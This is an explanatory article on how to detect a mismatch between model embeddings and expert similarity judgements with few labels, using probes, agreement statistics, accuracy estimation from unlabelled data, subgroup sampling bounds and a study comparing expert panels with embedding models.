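# Detecting mismatch between model embeddings and expert labels with few annotations

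## What representation mismatch is and how it shows up

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model assigns to an item such as a sentence, an X-ray image or a patient record. The vector may contain several hundred or several thousand numbers, whose values are set during training. In a useful model, items with related content have similar vectors. Search engines, recommendation systems and researchers sorting large document collections rely on this when they treat closeness between vectors as similarity of meaning.

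Representation mismatch occurs when that assumption fails by an expert's standards, so that items the expert treats as alike lie far apart in the embedding space, or items the expert separates lie close together. Researchers study the wider subject as "representational alignment", which *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree. The systems may be people, models, or one of each.

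The obvious check is to compare the vectors with expert labels (categories, ratings or similarity judgements from people trained in the domain). Few fields have enough of these labels, and the experts who could add more are usually busy.

### Distances, neighbours, clusters and probes

Most analysts compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. Cosine distance is one minus this value, so two vectors that point the same way have distance 0 and two at right angles have distance 1.

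A single distance means little by itself. Trained models place their vectors in a narrow cone, as *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine, and how high depends on the model. In E5, a widely used model, 82.6% of the sentence pairs in a standard test set had a cosine of 0.8 or more. A cosine distance of 0.20 may therefore indicate near-duplicates in one model and unrelated texts in another. An analyst can instead interpret the order of distances within one model.

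An item's nearest neighbours are the items at the smallest distances from it, and a cluster is a group of items that lie closer to each other than to the rest. Neighbours and clusters can look sensible and still miss the distinction that matters. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) checked whether the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1.6 million scientific papers belonged to the same citation community as that paper. Across four embedding models, 45–52% of neighbours shared the paper's sub-field, but only 15–21% shared its narrower research agenda. Citation communities are a reasonable stand-in for expert judgement because authors choose their references.

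Unlike cosine distance, a linear probe uses labels. The analyst freezes the embeddings and trains a simple classifier on them, f(x) = Wx + b, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The score is the share of held-out items that the classifier gets right, as *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) sets out. The weights W let the probe ignore nine hundred coordinates and use ten, whereas cosine distance includes them all.

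### Three incident reports

The following example is invented. A hospital holds three incident reports:

- A: a nurse gave a patient insulin twice.
- B: a ward stored insulin at too high a temperature.
- C: a nurse gave a patient warfarin, a blood thinner, twice.

A pharmacist who wants to prevent further incidents pairs A with C, because both are double doses that the same bedside check would catch. The model places A closer to B (distance 0.20) than to C (0.35), because the shared drug name affects the distances more than the shared cause does. A search for reports like A therefore returns B, the storage problem, first.

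People who are new to a field make the same kind of error. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped them by the governing law, such as conservation of energy. Both groups made about the same number of piles, so the count did not reveal the difference. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, report that attempts to replicate the study frequently fail because the contrast depends heavily on which problems the experimenter picks. The choice of examples can also hide a mismatch in embeddings. If every double dose in the hospital's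 files involved insulin, grouping by drug and grouping by cause would produce largely the same groups.

### Three situations that look alike

When a pharmacist's judgment conflicts with the embedding distances, there are three possible explanations, each needing a different remedy. The vector may contain no information about the cause. It may contain that information, but other content may affect the distances more. Or pharmacists may disagree about how to group the reports, in which case there is no single expert structure for the model to match.

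| Situation | Agreement between raters | Linear probe on held-out items | Distance comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction absent from the vector | High | Near chance | Conflicts with the experts |
| Distinction present but outweighed | High | Well above chance | Conflicts with the experts |
| Experts disagree among themselves | Low | No settled labels to score against | Matches some experts, not others |

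The distinction may be **absent** from the embedding. If a model reads only the first ten words of each report and the cause comes later, no processing of the vector can recover it, and a probe will score near chance. But a near-chance score doesn't prove that the distinction is absent, especially when labels are few. With more coordinates than labelled items, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training items and still fail on new ones, even when the vectors contain the distinction. A good score can also mislead. If all the reports of double doses came from one hospital, the probe might be detecting that hospital's house style. A feature that shapes the vectors but is irrelevant to the expert's distinction is called a confound.

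The distinction experts care about can be present in the embedding but **outweighed** by others. Suppose, still in the invented example, that each vector has length 1 and consists of three blocks of coordinates for general report style, drug and cause. Style contributes 0.45 of the squared length, drug 0.35 and cause 0.20. Blocks that match add their full contribution to the cosine, and blocks that differ add nothing. A and B match on style and drug, so their cosine is 0.80 and their distance 0.20. A and C match on style and cause, so their cosine is 0.65 and their distance 0.35. B is therefore closer to A, even though a probe that uses only the cause block separates double doses from storage problems perfectly. Doubling every coordinate in the cause block raises its contribution from 0.20 to 0.80 and the squared length from 1 to 1.60. The cosine of A and B then falls to 0.80/1.60 = 0.50,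 while that of A and C rises to 1.25/1.60 = 0.78, so C becomes A's nearest neighbour without any change to the model.

Real models show the same pattern. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, had three chat models hold conversations in 30 different personas, then tried to recover the persona from the models' internal vectors. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that a true member of a class ranks above a non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. Linear probes reached 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80 on the three models, while a vote among nearest neighbours by cosine similarity reached 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57 on the same vectors. Keeping only ten directions learned from the persona labels raised the neighbour scores to 0.91, 0.66 and 0.71. Keeping the ten directions along which the vectors varied most made the scores slightly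 worse than using all directions, so the directions of greatest variation were not the ones that best separated the personas. The gap between probes and neighbours was smaller for the sentiment of single sentences, at 0.03 to 0.09.

Mismatch also shows up with negation. In an example from Cao (2025), *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, one model gave the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a near-paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation. Cao then gave more weight to the coordinates that best separated paraphrases from negations and got much better results on negation tasks without changing the model. The vectors must therefore have already contained some information about negation.

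Distances alone would not have shown whether the embedding held a usable signal of negation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026), a paper on models that embed sounds and text together, reports that for one model, negating a concept changed the embedding only 0.12 times as much as swapping the concept for another. A change that small could be a weak trace of negation or a usable signal. The probe also has to use the same vector as the search, because a probe on a middle layer doesn't show what survives in the final embedding. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that detected negation with at least 99% accuracy in the image-and-text model CLIP, but it used the fourth layer of the text encoder, and later layers encoded negation less well.

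Labels may be **disputed** because experts differ. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement between two raters, p, for the agreement expected by chance, e: kappa = (p − e)/(1 − e). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Limmen, van Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026), in *Causes and types of voluntarily reported unintentional medication discrepancies in care transitions*, had two junior researchers independently code the causes of 992 real medication incidents. They agreed on 73.5%, with a kappa of 0.62. Agreement is lower on harder questions. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged whether 50 adverse drug reactions had been avoidable. Their overall kappa was 0.31, and the kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.12 to 0.75. A model that matched one of those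 reviewers exactly would conflict with most of the others.

When experts show low agreement, they may be answering different questions rather than holding different views of the subject. Similarity has no single definition, a point that *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) traces to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Two reports can involve the same drug but different causes. In *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity*, Hossain, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found that two annotators reached a kappa of 0.502 when they judged the overall similarity of documents, and 0.905 when the instructions named the aspect to compare. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, which may have inflated the second figure, but the gap is large. The pharmacist's colleagues should be told to group the reports by cause before anyone concludes that they disagree.

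Naming the criterion can also help the model. *SEFORA* (2026) reports that, for teachers' comments on student essays, several embedding-based measures correlated below 0.3 with annotators' similarity scores. The best correlation, 0.67, came from using a stronger model and adding a phrase before each comment to identify the type of text.

It makes sense to test agreement between raters first, because the other two tests assume the labels are reliable. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) first measured how consistently policy experts judged similarity, then found that embedding models fell 18–27 percentage points short of the experts' reliability.

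### Why high classification accuracy is not enough

A classifier trained on an embedding (a probe) can perform well even if the embedding misrepresents which categories are similar, because it needs only boundaries between them. Developers still often cite good classifier performance to defend an embedding. If ten well-separated clusters, one per type of incident, swapped positions, a retrained classifier would be as accurate as before, but double doses might no longer be closer to omitted doses than to storage faults. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes that a probe can even divide data that are spread evenly through the space, because it is trained with labels.

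Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, trained two models to assign posts to 28 Reddit communities, and accuracy levelled off near 0.83 and 0.87. They then compared the models' distances between the 17 mental-health communities with an expert table of shared symptoms, using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of distances over the same items. Training raised the correlations from 0.54 and 0.63 to 0.71 and 0.76. The embeddings in this study therefore moved closer to the experts' structure but still differed from it, and the accuracy figures did not measure how much.

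In computer vision, accuracy and alignment with human similarity judgements are more clearly distinct. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) point out in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* that many models with low alignment still classify images well. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger image models were more accurate but not consistently better aligned, although a learned linear transformation of their vectors substantially improved alignment. This improvement suggests that the vectors already contained much of the information people attend to, but that other information outweighed it.

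### The cost of asking about every pair

A complete answer would require a similarity judgement for every pair of items. N items form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 reports form 499,500 pairs. At ten seconds per pair, one pharmacist would need about 1,390 hours, or 35 working weeks, and measuring agreement takes at least two pharmacists. The Dutch database that Limmen and colleagues drew on received 32,261 reports in nineteen months, which form about 520 million pairs.

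Triplet judgements, which ask whether one item is closer to a second or a third, are easier to make, but there are even more of them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give the number for N items as N(N − 1)(N − 2)/2, which is about 498 million for 1,000 items. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes one of the largest collections, which has 4.7 million odd-one-out choices over 1,854 objects. Language models generated some of the choices, but the collection still covers less than half of one per cent of the possible sets of three.

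Category labels take far less work to collect. For a thousand reports, each rater assigns a thousand labels, and each pair of reports then counts as "same cause" or "different cause". But these labels cannot show degrees of similarity, such as a double dose being closer to an omitted dose than to a broken refrigerator.

### Subgroup failure

A subgroup, such as reports about children, is a part of the data that shares a meaningful trait. The trait may or may not be recorded. A subgroup failure is a mismatch concentrated in one subgroup while the rest of the data looks fine.

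An average over all reports can hide a mismatch in a small group. Suppose, in another invented example, that 950 of the hospital's 1,000 reports concern adults and 50 concern children. According to the pharmacist, the nearest neighbour has the same cause for 92% of the adult reports but only 40% of the children's. The overall rate is (950 × 0.92 + 50 × 0.40)/1,000 = 89.4%, which most teams would accept. If the children's rate fell to zero, the overall rate would still be 87.4%.

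The degree of mismatch can vary widely by subject. For the Gemini embedding model, Yoo found that on average 52.4% of a paper's neighbours shared its sub-field, but the figure was 68.1% in physics and 31.8% in biomedicine. Some of that gap comes from the measure, since physics has larger citation communities and a random neighbour is more likely to fall in the right one. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found in its image experiments that alignment was good for food and animals but poor for sports-related and royal objects.

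A small budget of expert labels makes the problem worse. If the pharmacist has time for 20 reports drawn at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them concerns a child. A random sample of 100 would contain about five reports about children, and with five reports, success rates of 40% and 80% differ by only two successes.

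## What theory says can be learned from no labels or few

A label-free measure is a number computed from the embeddings alone, such as how tightly the vectors cluster. These measures take little effort to compute, but they cannot detect representation mismatch on their own. The missing information has to come from assumptions or expert labels.

### Two experts and one embedding

Suppose a purchasing manager at the invented hospital also sorts the 1,000 incident reports. The manager groups them by drug, since several incidents with one drug may point to confusing packaging, while the pharmacist groups them by cause. If a report's nearest neighbour involves the same drug 90% of the time and the same cause 40% of the time, the embedding fits the manager's grouping but not the pharmacist's. Yet the vectors are the same for both experts, so any number computed from the vectors alone is also the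 same.

Let X be the table of vectors and M(X, E) the share of nearest neighbours that conflict with expert E's grouping. M is 0.10 for the manager and 0.60 for the pharmacist. A label-free measure g(X) does not depend on E, so it can equal at most one of these values. The best compromise, 0.35, is wrong by 25 percentage points for each expert. More unlabelled reports would not help, because they would enlarge X in the same way for both. Nor can g rank models correctly for both experts if one model groups by drug and another by cause, because the experts need opposite rankings and g gives only one.

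Even a single expert can group the same items differently for different tasks. *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* (Solomon, Medin and Lynch, 1999) describes a study of landscapers who sorted trees by use, into groups such as shade trees, ornamental trees and weed trees. When the same landscapers judged whether a biological property of one tree would hold for another, they relied on botanical taxonomy instead. An embedding that matched their sorting could therefore predict those judgments poorly.

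Text clustering has the same problem. Dasgupta and Ng (2014) point out in *Which Clustering Do You Want?* that a film review usually has more words about the plot than about the verdict, so an algorithm that groups reviews by their words will probably group them by plot. Their algorithm produces several alternative groupings and shows the user a few typical words from each. The user doesn't have to label any reviews, but still supplies the missing information by picking a grouping. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023) makes the general point that no data set has a unique best clustering, so the user must decide what kind they want.

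Label-free measures can still detect some failures. If a model gives every report the same vector, the distances between vectors cannot separate the reports into groups. If two models group the reports differently, at most one of them can match the pharmacist's grouping exactly. A label-free measure might also correlate with expert judgement across many models, but only experiments can show whether it does.

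### When unlabelled data can identify accuracy

A related theorem concerns the accuracy of classifiers. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, consider a developer with labelled data from an old setting and unlabelled data from a new one. They assume the developer has unlimited data, and so knows two things exactly:

- p_s(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y in the old setting;
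- p_t(x), the distribution of inputs in the new setting.

The developer does not know p_t(y|x), the probability of each label given an input in the new setting. According to the proposition, the developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting if and only if the known distributions and the assumptions about what changed leave only one possible p_t(y|x).

One half of the proof is that if only one p_t(y|x) is possible, the developer can use it to calculate any classifier's error rate. For the other half, suppose two versions, p and p′, both fit everything the developer knows but differ on some inputs that occur in the new setting. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever p gives label 1 a higher probability than p′ does, and 1 wherever p gives it a lower one. On all those inputs, the classifier errs more often under p than under p′. It therefore has two possible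 error rates, and the developer cannot tell from the data which is correct.

An invented example shows how far apart the possible accuracies can be. A classifier flags a report as a double dose if it contains the word "twice", and it uses no other information. In the old data, 200 of 1,000 reports are double doses. The classifier flags 180 of them, along with 320 of the 800 other reports, so it is right 66% of the time. In the new data it flags 800 of 1,000 reports. There are two simple explanations:

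| What stayed the same | Correct among flagged reports | Correct among unflagged reports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How double doses and other reports are worded (label shift) | 720 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 84% |
| What the word "twice" indicates about the cause (covariate shift) | 288 of 800 | 192 of 200 | 48% |

Under label shift, double doses have become more common, and 800 of the new reports describe one. Under covariate shift, more reports contain the word, but a flagged report is still a double dose only 36% of the time. Both explanations fit the old labels and the new texts perfectly. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of change.

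The theorem applies only partly to embedding mismatch. Neighbour agreement is the accuracy of a classifier that takes a report and its nearest neighbour as one input, labelled "same cause" or "different cause", and always predicts "same". If the assumptions determine the probability that each pair shares a cause, they also determine the neighbour agreement.

The converse does not carry over directly, because the proof uses a classifier chosen to reveal the difference between p and p′. Here the classifier always answers "same", so its accuracy depends only on the average probability across pairs. Two pharmacists could disagree about many individual pairs and still produce the same average. The analyst can therefore make weaker assumptions than the theorem requires, but without any, the average could be anything from 0 to 1. The proposition also concerns classes, so unlike the two-experts argument,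 it does not directly cover RSA with graded similarity ratings.

Garg and colleagues also built an estimator that works well for some kinds of change. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old items above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those items. The share of new items above the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on the new items. Across four image collections, the estimator's average error was 4.2–10.3 percentage points when the new images came from the same subgroups as the training images. The error rose to 6.6–18.3 points on subgroups the classifier had never seen, where an analyst would most need the estimate.

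### Assumptions about clusters and the input mix

A common assumption is that **classes form clusters**. If each of ten causes filled exactly one cluster, the pharmacist could label one report per cluster to classify all 1,000. An analyst who is testing for mismatch cannot assume this, because it is what the test is meant to check. But the analyst can treat it as a hypothesis and ask the pharmacist whether a few pairs of reports from the same cluster share a cause. A single pair with different causes refutes the strict version of the assumption. The check can still miss a small subgroup inside a large cluster if none of the chosen pairs includes a report from it.

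Another assumption is that **only the input mix has changed**, which is the covariate shift of the earlier example. Old labels then remain useful after reweighting:

new error rate = average over old items of [p_t(x)/p_s(x)] × (1 if wrong, 0 if right)

The ratio gives more weight to the kinds of item that have become more common. In the invented hospital, nearest neighbours shared the pharmacist's cause for 92% of adult reports and 40% of children's reports. Suppose a second hospital searches the same collection, but 30% of its own reports concern children. If the two rates carry over, the expected agreement is 0.70 × 92% + 0.30 × 40% = 76.4%. This estimate requires no labels for the new reports.

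The two rates apply at the second hospital only if experts at both hospitals use the same criterion and the reports within each age group are comparable. The old data must also cover every kind of report in the new data. If the first hospital treated no children, p_s(x) is zero for their reports and the formula is undefined. Reweighting can therefore detect that a known weak subgroup has grown, but it cannot assess a subgroup that is absent from the old labels.

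### Accuracy from independent labellers

A third approach requires at least three labellers, either people or programs, who err independently. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) traces the problem to Dawid and Skene, statisticians who studied how to grade doctors without knowing the right answers to their cases.

Let y be the correct label, +1 for a double dose and −1 for anything else, with half the reports in each class. Labeller i gives the label λi and is right with probability pi in both classes. Define ai as the average of λi × y, which equals 2pi − 1. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one who guesses. If the labellers err independently, then, because y² = 1,

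E[λ1λ2] = E[(λ1y)(λ2y)] = E[λ1y] × E[λ2y] = a1a2

Here E means the average over reports. The left-hand side requires no correct labels, because it is the share of reports on which the two labellers agree minus the share on which they disagree. The other two pairs give a1a3 and a2a3 in the same way, which makes three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third gives

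a1² = E[λ1λ2] × E[λ1λ3] / E[λ2λ3]

For example, suppose the three labellers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so a is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Labellers 1 and 2 then agree on 74% of reports, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Agreement minus disagreement is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives a1² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so a1 is 0.8 and labeller 1 is right 90% of the time.

The square root could also be −0.8. Labellers who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as labellers who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, note that their model has this symmetry unless logical constraints break it. For instance, nothing can be both a city and an animal, so a labeller who assigns both categories must have made a mistake. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating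 the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, instead assume that most labellers do better than chance. A few expert labels would also distinguish the two cases. Labeller 1 is nine times as likely to be right about a single expert-labelled report if its accuracy is 90% as it is if its accuracy is 10%.

Rare classes make the method harder to use. For classes of unequal size, Jaffe and colleagues replace E[λiλj] with the covariance of the two labellers' outputs, a measure of how far they vary together. It equals

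(1 − b²)(2πi − 1)(2πj − 1)

where πi is labeller i's accuracy averaged over the two classes and b is the difference between the class shares. With equal classes, b is 0. If double doses made up only 2% of reports, b would be −0.96 and the covariance would shrink to about a thirteenth of its balanced value. Random variation could then easily obscure it.

### How shared errors break the method

Suppose all three labellers are right 80% of the time, so each a is 0.6, but labellers 1 and 2 are copies of the same program. They always agree, so E[λ1λ2] is 1 instead of 0.36. The formula then gives a1² = 1 × 0.36/0.36 = 1, so the two copies appear to be perfect. It also gives a3² = 0.36 × 0.36/1, so labeller 3, the only independent one, appears to be right only 68% of the time.

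Shared errors can also be harder to see. Suppose that three embedding-based classifiers all sort reports by drug and make independent mistakes. The formula uses their agreement to calculate how accurately they sort by drug, but nothing in it reflects that the pharmacist wanted the reports sorted by cause. The two-experts argument applies here too, because the method measures accuracy against whatever distinction the labellers share, which may not be the expert's.

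Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* that more unlabelled data do not remove this bias. With more than five labellers and few enough dependent pairs, they can correct for it by estimating each labeller's accuracy from every possible trio and taking the median. They tested this on film reviews, with simple word-spotting rules as the labellers. They scored the resulting labels by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. With 40,000 unlabelled reviews, the uncorrected method scored 64.8 and the corrected one 68.1. Using 120 labelled reviews to estimate the rules' accuracies gave 68.9.

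Language models are tempting labellers because they are cheap, but they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority vote of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. For k models, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

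k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer current, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. People did better but were not independent either, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three data sets. Pharmacists who trained together might also make the same errors.

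A second model used as a check has the same weakness. Chen, Liu and colleagues note in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) that agreement with a check model overstates accuracy when both models make similar mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of reports, and the check model agrees with it on all of those and repeats half of its errors. The two then agree on 90% of reports, ten points above the classifier's accuracy.

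Disagreement between labellers is more informative than agreement, even without assuming that their errors are independent. If two labellers give different answers to a yes-or-no question on 30% of reports, at least one is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and at least one labeller is wrong on 15% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this reasoning by working out every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the labellers' answers, including cases where their errors are correlated. The approach can prove that a labeller falls short of a required accuracy, but not that all of them meet it, because labellers who always agree may all be wrong.

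### The chance of sampling a small subgroup

Expert labels on a random sample avoid most of these assumptions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes this point about methods such as prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combine a few expert labels with many machine predictions. These methods are valid because of how the analyst draws the labelled sample, so they need no theory of how the model errs. But a random sample may contain very few examples from a small subgroup.

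If a subgroup makes up a share q of a large collection, a random sample of n items contains nq of its members on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − q)^n. For a subgroup that makes up 2% of the collection and a sample of 200 labeled items, the expected number is 200 × 0.02 = 4 and the chance of none is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%.

| Subgroup's share of the data | Expected items in 200 labels | Chance of none in 200 labels | Labels needed to expect 30 items |
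|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | Below 0.01% | 300 |
| 5% | 10 | Below 0.01% | 600 |
| 2% | 4 | 1.8% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 2 | 13% | 3,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 37% | 6,000 |

The actual number varies around the expected number, and a sample of 200 has about a 24% chance of containing two or fewer items from the 2% subgroup. If the data contain ten separate subgroups of that size, the chance of missing at least one entirely is about 16%. With 1,500 labels, the sample will contain fewer than 30 items from the subgroup almost half the time, and reaching 30 with 95% probability requires about 2,000 labels.

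The analyst needs far fewer labels if the hospital's records identify the subgroup. An analyst who can filter for children's reports can draw 30 of them at random and ask the pharmacist for 30 labels instead of 1,500. If nobody has recorded the trait, the failure can go unnoticed even when the sample includes reports from the subgroup. Suppose the nearest neighbour has the wrong cause for 8% of ordinary reports and 60% of those in an unrecorded 2% subgroup. A sample of 200 would then contain about 18 mismatches, compared with 16 if the subgroup were no worse than the rest, and chance alone often produces a larger difference.

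Counting pairs instead of items does not solve the problem of having few labels, because pairs that share an item are not independent observations. Four labelled reports, for example, form six pairs, and each report appears in three of them. Two hundred labelled reports form 19,900 pairs, but these overlap in the same way and so provide less evidence than 19,900 independent observations would.

### What zero observed failures can show

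Suppose that the sample contains four reports from the subgroup and the pharmacist finds no mismatch in any of them. The observed failure rate is 0%, but the true rate could be much higher. Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an exact upper limit. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

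(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 4, the limit is about 53%. If the embedding failed on 53% of the subgroup, four random items would still all look fine about 5% of the time. Finding one mismatch among the four would still leave the rate very uncertain, with a 95% lower limit of about 1% and a 95% upper limit of about 75%.

For larger samples, the 95% upper limit after no failures in n items is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of the exact equation gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) ≈ −r, so r ≈ 3/n.

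| Items with no failures | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The shortcut is inaccurate for a sample of four items, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it only for samples above 30. The rule also applies within subgroups if n counts only the subgroup's items, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects within age groups. If all 200 sampled reports are free of mismatches, the overall failure rate is probably below 1.5%. But if the rate were 1.5% and every failure were in the subgroup that makes up 2% of reports, the embedding would have failed on 75% of that subgroup.

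## Experiments with small expert panels

Labelling items one at a time uses up expert time quickly. An expert can instead judge the similarity of every pair in a set by arranging the items on a surface, with similar items close together. Psychologists call this the spatial arrangement method. Rystrøm and colleagues based their Stakeholder Grounding Exercise (May 2026) on it and compared two panels of six experts with 32 embedding models.

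The Danish panel had five members from one political think tank and one outside AI researcher. At a half-day workshop, they arranged statements by technology practitioners about the obstacles to responsible AI and statements by local politicians about the future of welfare. The other panel was six PhD students who study AI and society. They used a web app to work with English descriptions of how US government agencies use AI.

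In each round, two experts separately arranged the same 20 statements on a two-dimensional canvas. The axes had no labels, so the experts chose what kind of similarity to show and could change this choice in the next round. Each Danish expert completed 14 rounds, and each student completed seven.

### What one arrangement provides

Twenty statements form 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs, so one canvas gives 190 distances. It also gives 20 × 171 = 3,420 triplet judgements, because each statement can serve as the anchor for the 171 pairs formed by the other 19, and one statement in each pair usually lies closer to the anchor. The students took 1–1.5 hours for seven rounds, or roughly nine to thirteen minutes per canvas. Rating 190 pairs separately at ten seconds each would take about 32 minutes.

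The 3,420 judgements are not independent, because they all come from the expert's 20 placements. These placements have 40 coordinates in total, but shifting, rotating or resizing the whole layout changes no judgement, so only 36 degrees of freedom matter. Moving a single statement changes 19 distances and can affect 513 triplet judgements.

In one example of this overlap from the US texts, a student put a project that counts birds from sound recordings almost on top of a tool that searches leasing documents, and far from an email sorter. With the bird project as the anchor, the best embedding model also placed the leasing tool closer than the email sorter. With the leasing tool as the anchor, it did not place the bird project closer than the email sorter. The ratios of the two distances in these judgements, 69.9 and 70.1, are so similar that both almost certainly come from one canvas. The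 student's single placement therefore counted as both a match and a mismatch with the model.

Rystrøm and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the experts, and then the triplets within each expert's data. Resampling triplets as if they were independent probably makes the intervals too narrow.

### Measuring agreement

Many triplet judgements are near-ties. If a pharmacist places report A 4 cm from B and 5 cm from C, the difference may mean nothing, but if the distances are 4 cm and 16 cm, the pharmacist clearly meant to put A with B. The separation ratio is the longer distance divided by the shorter one, which is 1.25 in the first case and 4 in the second. The researchers kept only triplets whose ratio exceeded a threshold τ. When they compared two experts, they kept a triplet only if both experts' ratios exceeded τ.

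They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

With two possible answers, chance disagreement is 0.5. If P is the share of triplets on which two raters agree, observed disagreement is 1 − P, and so

α = 1 − (1 − P)/0.5 = 2P − 1

A score of −1 would mean the raters always chose opposite answers. Agreement between experts rose with the threshold and reached α ≈ 0.8, or agreement on 90% of triplets, at τ ≈ 3.1. The researchers averaged α over a range of thresholds to avoid depending on a single one. On the responsible-AI statements, the experts' average α was about 0.64, or agreement on 82% of triplets.

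### The gap between models and experts

The researchers then treated each model as an extra rater and compared it with each expert. Even the best models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. The gap in α is twice the gap in raw agreement, because α = 2P − 1, where P is raw agreement.

| Statements | Gap in α, in points (interval) | Gap in raw agreement, in points |
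|---|---|---|
| Danish, future of welfare | 18.2 (16.2–20.3) | 9.1 |
| Danish, responsible AI | 26.9 (25.7–28.7) | 13.5 |
| US government uses of AI | 16.1 (11.0–20.9) | 8.1 |

The best model overall, paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet, had an α of 0.39, which means it agreed with an expert on about 70% of triplets, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting shared words did much worse, with scores between −0.17 and 0.10 on the three collections, so the model was detecting more than shared vocabulary. For models that accept instructions, changing the instructions raised scores by at most 0.08.

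The comparison favours the experts in one respect. A triplet counted towards expert agreement only if both experts had separated it clearly, but it counted towards a model's score if one expert had. Triplets that two people both find clear are probably easier. That difference in difficulty cannot explain the whole gap, because a substantial gap remained when Rystrøm and colleagues correlated all the distances without a threshold. Larger models might also do better, since apart from three OpenAI products, the researchers tested only models with under a billion parameters.

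A model gives each statement one fixed vector, whereas an expert can place it differently in every round. To find out how much this restriction lowers scores, the researchers combined all the experts' canvases into a single map with 10 or 20 dimensions. The best embedding models scored below this map by 13.5 points on welfare, 14.7 on responsible AI and 29.9 on the US texts. One position per statement can therefore reproduce much of the experts' structure. The comparison favors the map, though, because the researchers built it from the same canvases they used to score it.

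### Where the best model went wrong

To see what kind of mistakes the best model made, the researchers read triplets that an expert had separated by a ratio above 13. The anchor in their main example is a complaint that comprehensive central regulation leaves municipalities too little freedom. The experts put it closer to "It takes too long to revise the Budget Law" than to a statement about social inequality and polarisation. They see the Budget Law as a form of central regulation, so to them both statements describe the same constraint.

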